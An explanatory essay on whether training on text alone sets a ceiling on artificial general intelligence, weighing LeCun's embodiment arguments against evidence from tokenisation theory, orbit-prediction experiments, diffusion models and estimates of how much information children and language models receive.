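# Text-Trained and Embodied Learning: Does the Gap Set a Ceiling on Artificial General Intelligence?

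## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could solve problems as flexibly as a person, in any field and on any task. This definition follows 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*; other researchers define it differently. Many of the systems that people now propose as steps towards AGI are language models. These are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, that first learn to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers disagree about how far towards AGI this kind of learning can lead.

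The best-known doubter is Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that training on text alone will never bring AI to human level, because text contains only a narrow, abstract part of what people know. On the other side, Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent system needs some connection to a reality outside its symbols but does not need a body. Others point out that language models have repeatedly done things that, according to arguments like LeCun's, they could not do.

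The two camps often talk past each other. "Text-only" is a poor description of most current models, and "never" can mean several things.

### How a language model learns

Training typically starts with about 20 trillion tokens of text, by LeCun's estimate. A program cuts the text into these tokens, which are often short words and otherwise pieces of longer ones. Each token has a number in a fixed list, and the model receives only these numbers.

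Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the list as the next one. For "The glass fell off the table and", a model early in training might give "broke" a probability of 0.01. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "broke", the penalty is about 4.6. If a better model had given it a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.69. The program shifts each of the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then moves on to the next prediction. *Beyond Big Data* (Mandal and Sengupta, 2026) compares next-token prediction to a phone suggesting the next word of an email, except that the "next" item may be the 501st. No one programs in what a glass is, so any information the model comes to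 contain about glasses and falling is there because it helped with prediction.

A model with only this training continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well. So developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a version in which a large team of people scores answers to sample queries, and a second neural network learns to predict the score a person would give. Developers now also use programs to score outputs, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. This matters for the argument because a model trained this way learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from existing text.

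Most current models also take in images, which makes them multimodal. A common method cuts an image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, which the network processes alongside the text tokens.

### Learning to pour

A small child learning to pour water from a jug into a cup tilts the jug and nothing happens, so she tilts it further. The water rushes out, the weight in her hand shifts, and some of the water spills on the table. Next time she slows down sooner. She sees the level rise and hears the pitch climb as the cup fills, and she adjusts her hand within a fraction of a second of each change. After some weeks she can pour from a jug she has never held before, though she couldn't explain how she does it.

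Embodied learning is a continuing loop in which a learner senses the physical world, acts on it and senses the result. Three features of this loop have no obvious counterpart in next-token prediction. The signals are continuous, the learner's own action determines what she senses next, and the learning has no set end.

In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1998) said that very young children know a great deal about water, but that writing this knowledge down as a theory would be a massively complex task. A child manages without the theory because she has handled water in thousands of situations and has learned what to do in each.

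*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a 2022 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute on how much intelligence depends on embodied learning. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that patients temporarily paralysed by a drug stay conscious and go on thinking, even though they cannot act on anything. Another participant added that people with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move, have written whole books by blinking, but that they clearly developed their minds through earlier dealings with the world. These cases show that thinking can continue without bodily action, but the disagreement about language models is over whether a mind could form without it.

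### Four claims that travel together

People who say that text is not enough usually have at least one of these in mind, and often all of them at once.

- Text is discrete, while the world is continuous. If the difference matters, then some distinctions disappear before learning begins, and no quantity of further text brings them back.
- Text leaves out most of what the senses supply. If so, a model will be weak wherever people do not bother to write things down, and the remedy is other data, such as video, with no need for a body.
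- A reader observes and does not act. If action is essential, a model can learn which events go together but not which of them cause which, and adding video will not help, because watching is not acting either.
- Training stops, while life goes on. If that is the trouble, a model may be highly skilled on the day of its release and still fail to grow into a new job as an employee does, however rich its original data.

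The remedies differ, so an experiment that refutes one claim may not affect the others. If a text-only model turned out to know a lot about colour, that would be evidence that text omits less than it seems to, but almost no evidence about whether a model can keep learning after its release. The claims also apply unevenly to current systems. Image training partly addresses the complaint about omission, and reinforcement learning partly addresses the complaint about passivity, at least inside a computer, but training still ends in both cases.

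### Where the arguments come from

All of these claims are older than language models. They were first directed at symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and hand-written rules. Its founding hypothesis, from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, was that a physical symbol system, roughly a digital computer, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

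Dreyfus had been attacking this programme since 1965. His central point was that common sense is know-how rather than knowledge of facts. A novice driver follows a rule, such as changing gear when the speedometer reads 10, whereas an expert changes gear without thinking of a rule. When engineers ask an expert for rules, he falls back on the ones he used as a beginner, and the resulting program performs like a beginner. Part of this argument now favours language models, because nobody programs them with rules and they learn a vast number of patterns from examples, much as Dreyfus's chess grandmaster does. But Dreyfus also thought that know-how comes from dealing with the real world, and this still counts against language models because a text is somebody else's report of such dealings.

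The roboticist Hans Moravec came to a related view by building machines. In *Robots That Rove* (1984) he recalled the first systems that joined a camera and an arm to a computer, in the 1960s. Programs had already handled chess, geometry and calculus problems, but more powerful computers running larger programs could only "sometimes, with luck" find a block on a table and grab it. In 1988 he stated what is now called Moravec's paradox, that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult at checkers or on intelligence tests, and hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to perfect sensing and moving, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works because those older abilities support it.

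LeCun makes largely the same argument as Moravec, with language in place of checkers. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language has proved easy for machines and the real world hard, and noted that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). That spring, he had told an audience at Brown University that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

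In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad instead asked how a symbol comes to mean anything. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to further entries. This is very difficult but possible for a person who already speaks another language, and codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language, and he held that a purely symbolic program is in the same position. Such a program lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing outside language that it stands for.

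He also sketched a solution in which a system would keep analogue copies of what reaches its senses, such as the many shapes that a horse casts on the retina. It would then learn to detect the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, and the word "horse" would name whatever sets off that detector. Once the system has grounded some elementary words this way, it can learn the rest from sentences. For example, a learner who can pick out horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a description. The scheme therefore requires less sensory learning than people sometimes suppose, because language may supply everything beyond the elementary categories.

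It is unclear whether the symbol grounding problem applies to language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI and was hopeful about a solution. He proposed using neural networks to learn the feature detectors. A text-only language model is an awkward case for him because it is a neural network trained only on symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the problem directly to such models, on the ground that written words are as ungrounded as any other symbols.

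Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, went furthest, arguing in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) and a companion paper that AI research should start from mobile robots. Ma and Narayanan read him as holding that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world merely make it more efficient. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that a program can sense and act in them at far lower cost than a robot can in a building. Ma and Narayanan now make much the same case for a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and earns money. If they are right, what text-trained systems lack is the ability to act, and a body is only one way to provide it.

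### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who agree on which claim they are discussing can still disagree about how strong it is. An absolute ceiling is a level that a kind of training cannot pass with any amount of data or computing power. A practical ceiling is one that it could pass in principle, but only with more data or computing power than anyone can obtain. A still weaker claim is that there is only a delay, meaning that the training will reach a given level, but later than some other method would.

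Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose that a text-only model answers 40 per cent of questions about pouring wrongly after training on 2 trillion tokens, and 20 per cent wrongly after 20 trillion, so that the error halves each time the text grows tenfold. With D for the number of tokens in trillions, the pattern is

error = 20% × (D / 20)^(−0.3).

The result refutes the claim that text-only models can never get below 30 per cent. But getting down to 1.25 per cent would take four more tenfold increases in text, to 200,000 trillion tokens, and LeCun estimates that nearly all the text on the public internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion. That leaves a practical ceiling. If researchers found a way to extract ten times as much from each token every two years, this ceiling would become a delay of eight years. An absolute ceiling would exist only if the formula had an extra constant,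 say 10 per cent, that no amount of text could remove.

Moravec's robots followed roughly this sequence. The Stanford Cart, which he retired in 1980, could cross a cluttered room by sight. It moved a metre at a time, with about 15 minutes of computing before each step, and the trip took around five hours, as long as its batteries lasted. This showed that a computer can steer by camera, but the Cart was too slow to be useful for carrying things. By 1984 a successor made the trip in under an hour, and Moravec estimated that driving outdoors at a few kilometres an hour would take processors about 100 times faster than his laboratory's mainframes. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he still blamed the poor senses of machines on a shortage of computing power. Critics would have been wrong to treat the Cart's slowness as a limit in principle.

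The present debate has the same ambiguity. LeCun and Jake Browning plainly asserted an absolute ceiling. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* quotes them as writing that language models would remain far below the human level "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Ma and Narayanan, answering the objection that digital environments carry too little information, call this shortage "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one", and they concede that AI will probably arise first in systems with bodies. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a remark that would fit any of the three readings.

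A failed test cannot settle which reading is right, because a larger model may pass it next year. Defending an absolute ceiling requires showing that some necessary information cannot be conveyed in text at all. The most direct attempt to show this starts from the fact that tokens are discrete.

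## Does turning the world into discrete tokens limit what can be learned?

A planet can be anywhere along its orbit, but a token is one entry in a finite list, so turning positions into tokens means rounding them and losing some detail. This would create an absolute ceiling only if intelligence required the lost detail and a learner with senses had access to it.

### Rounding, sampling and noise

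Suppose a program divides the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, where one AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 equal bins and gives each bin its own token. Each bin is 100/7,000 ≈ 0.014 AU wide, or about 2.1 million kilometres. If the program reads each token back as the middle of its bin, the quantisation error, the gap between a coordinate's true value and the recorded one, is at most half a bin, or about 1.1 million kilometres. Picking one of 7,000 bins takes log₂ 7,000 ≈ 12.8 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of bins and halves the largest possible error, so ten extra bits reduce it to about 1,000 kilometres.

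A finer grid doesn't require a larger vocabulary of tokens. Two tokens in a row can distinguish 49 million positions, each about 300 kilometres wide, if the second subdivides the bin that the first picks out. Decimal numbers work the same way with only ten digits. A longer text can therefore state a position more precisely, and although the error never reaches zero, it can be made as small as anyone likes.

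Recording a moving thing also means dividing time into discrete samples, which can be done without losing any information. Under the sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequency above some limit B, more than 2B evenly spaced samples a second determine it completely, including its values between the samples. Compact discs use 44,100 samples a second because people hear frequencies only up to around 20,000 cycles a second. But according to the reference article *Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem*, the theorem covers only functions whose Fourier transform (the breakdown of a signal into frequencies) is zero outside a finite region. No signal that starts and stops meets this condition exactly, and the sound of a glass hitting the floor is far from meeting it. Engineers therefore filter out the highest frequencies before sampling, which loses the information they carried.

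Sampling too slowly can make fast motion look slow. Mercury orbits the Sun every 88 days, so it completes about 2.08 orbits between observations made six months apart. Those observations would look much like those of a planet that completes only 0.08 of an orbit in the same time. But the theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, and prior knowledge about the world can make up for missing samples. An astronomer who knows the Sun's mass can work out Mercury's period from its distance from the Sun and rule out the slower orbit.

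The deeper reason why rounding need not matter is noise. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows how noise limits the information a signal can carry. For the simplest kind of noise, a single reading carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) usable bits, where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. If a sensor's noise is a thousandth of the size of its signal, the power ratio is a million and the limit is about 10 bits. The sensor's output voltage may be a real number with infinitely many decimals, but the decimals after the first few describe the noise, so a recorder that keeps 16 bits loses almost nothing usable. Averaging repeated readings helps, but each extra bit takes roughly four times as many readings, and the total is still finite. The child with the water jug has noisy nerves, so she too works with a limited number of bits.

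In a chaotic system, such as one pendulum hanging from another, tiny differences grow until they determine the outcome, including differences lost when measurements are rounded into tokens. If errors double every second, one extra bit of precision extends the forecast by one second. Animals with noisy senses face the same limit, and they manage by looking again.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

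In one body of theory, continuity would confer extra computing power. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a neural network whose weights can be any real numbers could compute things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) can compute. Because a real number has infinitely many digits, one weight can hold the answers to infinitely many questions, and the network reads them off as needed. If brains did this, they could compute things that no digital machine ever could.

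But the scheme needs every digit to be exact. Maass and Orponen showed in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that arbitrarily small amounts of analogue noise reduce such models to the power of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, limits them further. Maass and Sontag report in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize* that recurrent analogue networks with such noise fail to recognise many patterns that a finite automaton can handle. This noise can knock the network from one state into another at any step, so its memory of early inputs fades.

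Digital memory avoids the problem by rounding each value back to the nearest permitted one before noise can build up. Rounding loses a little information at the start, then protects the rest. Any real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so it is technically a finite automaton too, and its computational limits are much the same as those of a noisy brain.

I would not expect an absolute ceiling from this direction, then.

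 Discreteness can still be expensive, though, and the best evidence about the expense comes from experiments with simulated planets.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, and Newton later found the law that explains the shape. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained to predict planets' positions would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and converted them into 20 billion tokens using the grid described above, with 7,000 bins per coordinate. Observations were a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. The transformer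 had 109 million adjustable numbers and its training data contained no English, so the experiment tests the training method rather than a language model.

The model predicted positions far more accurately than a rule that just repeats the last position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its star proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the model could draw on anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program produced a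 different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so the distance to the star made no difference. For comparison, they gave a very simple predictor the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

They concluded that the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of its data over others, did not favour Newtonian mechanics. A small trial with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results, but the prompt did not identify the missing numbers as forces, and those models are now well behind the best.

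A similar weakness appears even without rounding. Vafa and colleagues found it in models trained on Othello, a board game in which each move is one of 60 squares and a token records it perfectly, so a finer grid could not help. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Apparently the model had kept enough of the position to predict the next token, and not much more.

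Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute their test in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen, and fitted only a linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal activity. On unfamiliar orbits, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. They also noticed that every star in the retraining data had the same mass, so the network could fit the data without preserving a general rule.

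This is a good reason to doubt that the five absurd formulas show what the original model contained, but it doesn't show that the model had found Newton's law. The frozen readout was still off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula recovered from it had a 1/r² term plus a leftover part. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a quantity can be read from a network even if the network doesn't use it.

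### What the tokens cost

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the problem to the tokens. A transformer stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Here each embedding had 768 numbers, which were random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their initial embeddings are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data that these two bins are neighbours, and do the same for thousands of other pairs.

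Liu and colleagues tested how well the trained model released by Vafa and colleagues had learned the planet's position. They looked for the direction in its embeddings that best matched each true coordinate and measured the fit by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. Despite this fairly high score, a circular orbit passed through the embeddings came out as four fuzzy clouds, which kept the planet's quadrant roughly right but scrambled its place within the quadrant. Distances calculated from such a map are unreliable, which matters because gravity depends on distance.

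Internò's team read the force from the ninth of the network's twelve layers, while the 0.86 figure is for its input embeddings. Both results could be right if later layers repair some of the damage. The force did become easier to read in deeper layers, up to the ninth.

Liu and colleagues then measured what a good map costs, using a simpler problem in which a point swings back and forth along a line. They varied the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V, and fitted a scaling law, a formula for how performance changes with such quantities:

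1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

The left-hand side is the shortfall from a perfect map. Doubling V multiplies it by 2^1.33 ≈ 2.5, and D must grow by a factor of 2^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 2.2 to cancel this. Doubling the number of bins adds one bit and halves the rounding error, so each halving needs about 2.2 times as much data, and ten halvings need about 3,000 times as much.

I.e. precision that costs ten bits on paper may cost a fortune in training.

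The exact multiple is not very reliable, because the fit covers only 64 to 1,024 bins and at most about 100,000 tokens. With 7,000 bins, progress slowed markedly as the data approached 100 million tokens. Lengthening embeddings beyond about eight numbers per token hardly helped, so a bigger model would not obviously fix this.

Using fewer bins helped a great deal. But 128 bins across 100 AU would each be 0.78 AU wide, and Mercury's whole orbit would fit inside one of them. The best number of bins lies in between and rises with the amount of data. All of this applies to a design that gives each bin its own token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit has only ten symbols to learn, but it also has to learn what a digit's position means.

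### Continuous coordinates and a different failure

Vafa and colleagues tried feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers instead of tokens, so that nearby positions would have nearby values from the start. This worked less well than sorting the coordinates into bins, which counts against the idea that discreteness is the problem.

Liu and colleagues found that the cause was compounding error. They gave a model the first 50 points of an orbit and had it generate the next 50, with each prediction becoming part of the input for the one after. A small first error made the next input slightly wrong, in a way that had never occurred in training, and the errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens limit this drift because every output has to be one of the permitted bins, much as digital memory restores a noisy voltage to the nearest permitted level.

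To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions in the input while still training the model to predict the correct next position, so it learned to recover from a slightly wrong history. A noise level of 0.1 worked best, on orbits with half-lengths from 0.5 to 2 in the same units. That noise is far larger than the width of any sensible bin. When the noise level and the number of bins were each tuned for the best result, models using continuous coordinates beat those using tokens at every amount of data tested. Without the noise, they could lose to the best token models when data was plentiful, which is the situation Vafa and colleagues were in.

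Even then, the successful model had learned the elliptical shape of orbits rather than the law of gravity. Given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the geometry of the orbit, such as its length and width, almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the two most recent positions, the internal activity encoded the force better (0.999) than the geometry (about 0.9).

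Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. If r₀ is the planet's position now, r₋₁ its position one step ago and Δt the time between steps, the next position is approximately

r₊₁ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋₁ + a(r₀)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last is the bend due to gravity, where a(r₀) is the acceleration at the current position. A model that has only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the bend to predict well. Every star in this simulation also had the same mass, which helped because a star's mass can't be worked out from two positions alone. In the original data, the masses varied.

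By the same formula, rounding can hide the effect of gravity over short intervals. With a week between observations, the bend in the Earth's path is 0.0145 AU, almost exactly the width of one of the 7,000 bins. For a planet 30 times as far from a star like the Sun, the bend is 900 times smaller and is lost in the rounding. Positions 30 weeks apart show a bend as large as the Earth's weekly one, so the information is still in the sequence, but a model needs a long history to recover it. Coarse tokens therefore favour the long histories that led to ellipses.

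Tokenisation did harm learning in this case, and it also gave the model a wrong bias by starting it off as though neighbouring places were unrelated. But continuity alone was not enough for the model to learn Newton's law. The researchers also had to limit how many past positions it used, and they chose the limit already knowing that Newton's equation needs only two. Training did not favour the law either. The models with long histories made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian kind would do better in situations unlike anything in the training data. This is plausible, since an ellipse no longer describes the orbit once a second star passes nearby.

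*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) later improved the forecasts while keeping the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction. It also trained the model to estimate each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its turning motion that stays constant along an orbit. The mean squared error of the forecast positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU over three training runs. However, the error of the model without this second task varied greatly from run to run, and part of the gain may have come from the extra labels, which carry information about mass and velocity. When both versions received masses and velocities as inputs, the improvement was smaller and appeared in three of five runs.

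Another of their models estimated each body's next move from its distance and motion relative to the others, and reduced the mean squared error to 0.063. This is a typical miss of about 0.25 AU, or 18 bins. Rounding alone would contribute a mean squared error of only about 0.00002, so the width of the bins directly accounted for very little of the remaining error.

Models that work with continuous quantities have comparable trouble. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined three systems that learn to control simple simulated devices, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. Each system also learns a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. None of the systems solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. They did worse learning from images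 than from exact positions and velocities, and one recurring problem was working out velocity from images.

### Next words and next frames

LeCun makes a stronger argument, that the problem comes from the continuous world rather than from tokens. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that nobody can predict exactly which word comes next, but a model can easily give a probability for each word because there are finitely many. He says that computing a useful distribution over the possible next frames of a video is "mathematically intractable". He thinks that attempts to "tokenize the world" by cutting video into small squares and feeding them to a giant model do not work very well.

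On this account discreteness is an advantage, and a large part of the reason why language models succeeded first.

Images and passages of text both have too many possible versions for a model to list a probability for each. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^9,864 possible versions, and a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500. A language model instead gives probabilities for one token at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A model can treat an image the same way, pixel by pixel, because digital images and video are already discrete. The number of possible frames therefore does not distinguish video from text.

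A more serious difficulty arises when a model must make a single continuous prediction. For example, a ball that hits a post might bounce to −1 on the left or +1 on the right, equally often. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 0, where the ball never goes. In video prediction, this averaging produces a blur. The network needs a way to represent "left or right, but not the middle".

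Diffusion models, which generate continuous data such as images and video, have one. LeCun himself describes the method in the same conversation. A program adds noise to a real example, and a network learns which way to move the result to reduce the noise. For the ball, let x be the noisy position and σ the size of the noise. The best estimate of the original position is tanh(x/σ²). With heavy noise, σ = 2, a noisy position of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.07, close to the useless average. With σ = 0.5, the same position gives 0.83, because the ball is much more likely to have gone right.

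To generate a new outcome, the program starts from pure noise and reduces σ in small steps, each time moving the point part of the way towards the current estimate. At first the point moves around near the middle. As the noise falls, it moves towards one side and ends up near −1 or +1, about half the time each. The network only needs to give a direction to move at each point, so it never has to list every outcome or make the probabilities add up to one. It can learn these directions for an image with millions of numbers as well as for a ball on a line. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) credits diffusion models, along with large language models, with a qualitative shift in the field.

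So LeCun's claim is too strong if it means that machines cannot learn to produce varied and realistic continuous data. It is more defensible as a claim about stating the probability of a particular frame, which a diffusion model does not do directly. A model can also draw a plausible next frame without getting the physics right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite work by Motamed and colleagues showing that video models whose output looks realistic still violate basic physical principles, much as the transformer predicted orbits without finding gravity.

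LeCun's better argument is that predicting every detail of a video is wasteful. Most of what changes from one frame to the next, such as the flicker of leaves behind a moving car, is impossible to predict and irrelevant to what the car will do. He would rather have a model predict an abstract summary that omits such details, as the ideal gas law predicts pressure without tracking individual molecules. This argument is about which details to keep, so it applies whether or not the pixels are continuous. In text, the writer has already chosen which details to keep. Someone who writes "the car turned left" omits the leaves, which makes the sentence easy to learn from, but also omits much about the car that another learner might need.

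## How much of the world does text leave out?

The sentence about the turning car also omits how hard the driver braked and how the tyres sounded. In *AI and the limits of language*, Jacob Browning, a philosopher who works on AI, and LeCun argue that because of such omissions, nothing trained only on language will ever think as people do. Their essay came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT.

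They start from the premise that every way of recording something compresses it, and that what gets lost depends on the method. Language conveys objects, their properties and their relations well, but it conveys irregular shapes, motion and the small adjustments a surfer makes on a wave poorly. Pictures capture some of this easily and practised skill captures more, so reading a score differs from hearing the music, and both differ from being able to play it. Pictures have gaps too, since no one can paint "either Picasso or Twombly".

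Browning and LeCun then argue that people understand language only because they already know a great deal that it leaves out. "The box was in the pen" is ambiguous, but anyone who knows how big boxes and pens are will think of a playpen. Writers leave out most of this background because their readers share it, so more text would have the same gaps. In Browning and LeCun's view, a system that learns only from text ends up like a student who has picked up the jargon of a course but can't do the lab work.

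Language clearly omits a lot. The second step of the argument is weaker, because background knowledge need not come from the senses. Many sentences mention the size of a box or a pen, and a model could learn from them that a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Browning and LeCun grant that a system must acquire some real skills to predict words well, since a word problem has few right answers and endless wrong ones. Later models can also do some of what Browning and LeCun thought impossible, but the pair's argument depends on how much background knowledge is never written down and whether intelligence needs it, not on those examples. LeCun has tried to estimate how much is left out.

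### The four-year-old and the internet

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Some two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. If each carries one byte a second, the brain has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes,

or 115 terabytes. A language model's 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, come to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, presented these figures in September of that year. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, his lecture at Brown, used them again and added that a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the text.

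Eighteen months before the first of these talks, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, had put the child 50 times ahead. His inputs were different then:

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text, in bytes | 0.2 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^14 |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total seen by the child, in bytes | 11.5 × 10^14 | 1.15 × 10^14 |
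| Child's total divided by model's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

The ratio fell by a factor of 45, but only a factor of 3 came from training models on more text. A factor of 1.5 came from counting more bytes per token. (Two bytes can represent only 65,536 tokens, and many vocabularies are now larger.) The remaining factor of 10 came from a lower estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries.

LeCun's slides give no reason for that revision, but the new figure looks more plausible than the old one. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people take in and use information, estimates that a strongly stimulated fibre can send about 50 pulses a second, each carrying roughly 2 bits. That is 12.5 bytes a second, so the old figure implied that the child's eyes worked close to their limit all day. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a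 forum post that checked the 2024 numbers, cites an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes, which matches the new figure.

LeCun concluded in 2024 that people take in far more information through their senses than through language (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In the caption on his newer slides, he still puts a four-year-old ahead of the language model in information received, but the lead is a factor of 1.3, which is meaningless when one of the inputs to the comparison has just changed by a factor of ten.

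### Do bytes measure the right thing?

A child who stares at a white wall for ten seconds takes in 20 megabytes by LeCun's count, about as much as thirty novels. Nearly all of those bytes are redundant, because the view barely changes from one moment to the next. Text is redundant too, though less so. Zheng and Meister use Shannon's estimate that English carries about 1 bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At five characters a word, LeCun's 20 trillion words hold about 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes, a seventh of his figure for text. Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for what a child sees, but LeCun's figure for vision would surely shrink by much more.

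LeCun's answer, as summarised in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another. If the parts were unrelated, as in pure noise, there would be nothing to learn. LeCun is right, so a highly redundant source can be excellent training data. But the number of bytes is still a poor measure of how much knowledge a source provides, because the five-hundredth hour in the same kitchen adds as many bytes as the first and much less knowledge.

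LeCun's own research gives another reason to doubt that a child's main advantage is the sheer amount of visual data. V-JEPA 2, a video model he described in the Brown lecture, trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Hours of video and hours of childhood are not the same thing, since a child has two eyes, moves about and chooses where to look. Still, if the amount of data were the main advantage, a model like this should have removed much of it. Yet in the same lecture LeCun said that current robots come nowhere near the intelligence of a cat.

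People who are blind from birth receive no visual data and are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that require sight, as a commenter pointed out in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. The commenter added that a fair comparison would also count the images that current models train on.

LeCun's preference for predicting abstract summaries supports the same conclusion. If unpredictable detail is worth discarding, 115 terabytes is only an upper limit on the amount of useful data.

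### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that what remains is typically on the order of 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at 1 bit per character. They get similar results for very different activities. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, so he takes in 65/5.5 ≈ 12 bits a second. Their table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

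Over 16,000 hours, 10 bits a second adds up to 72 megabytes. LeCun's figure for the same four years is 1.6 million times larger.

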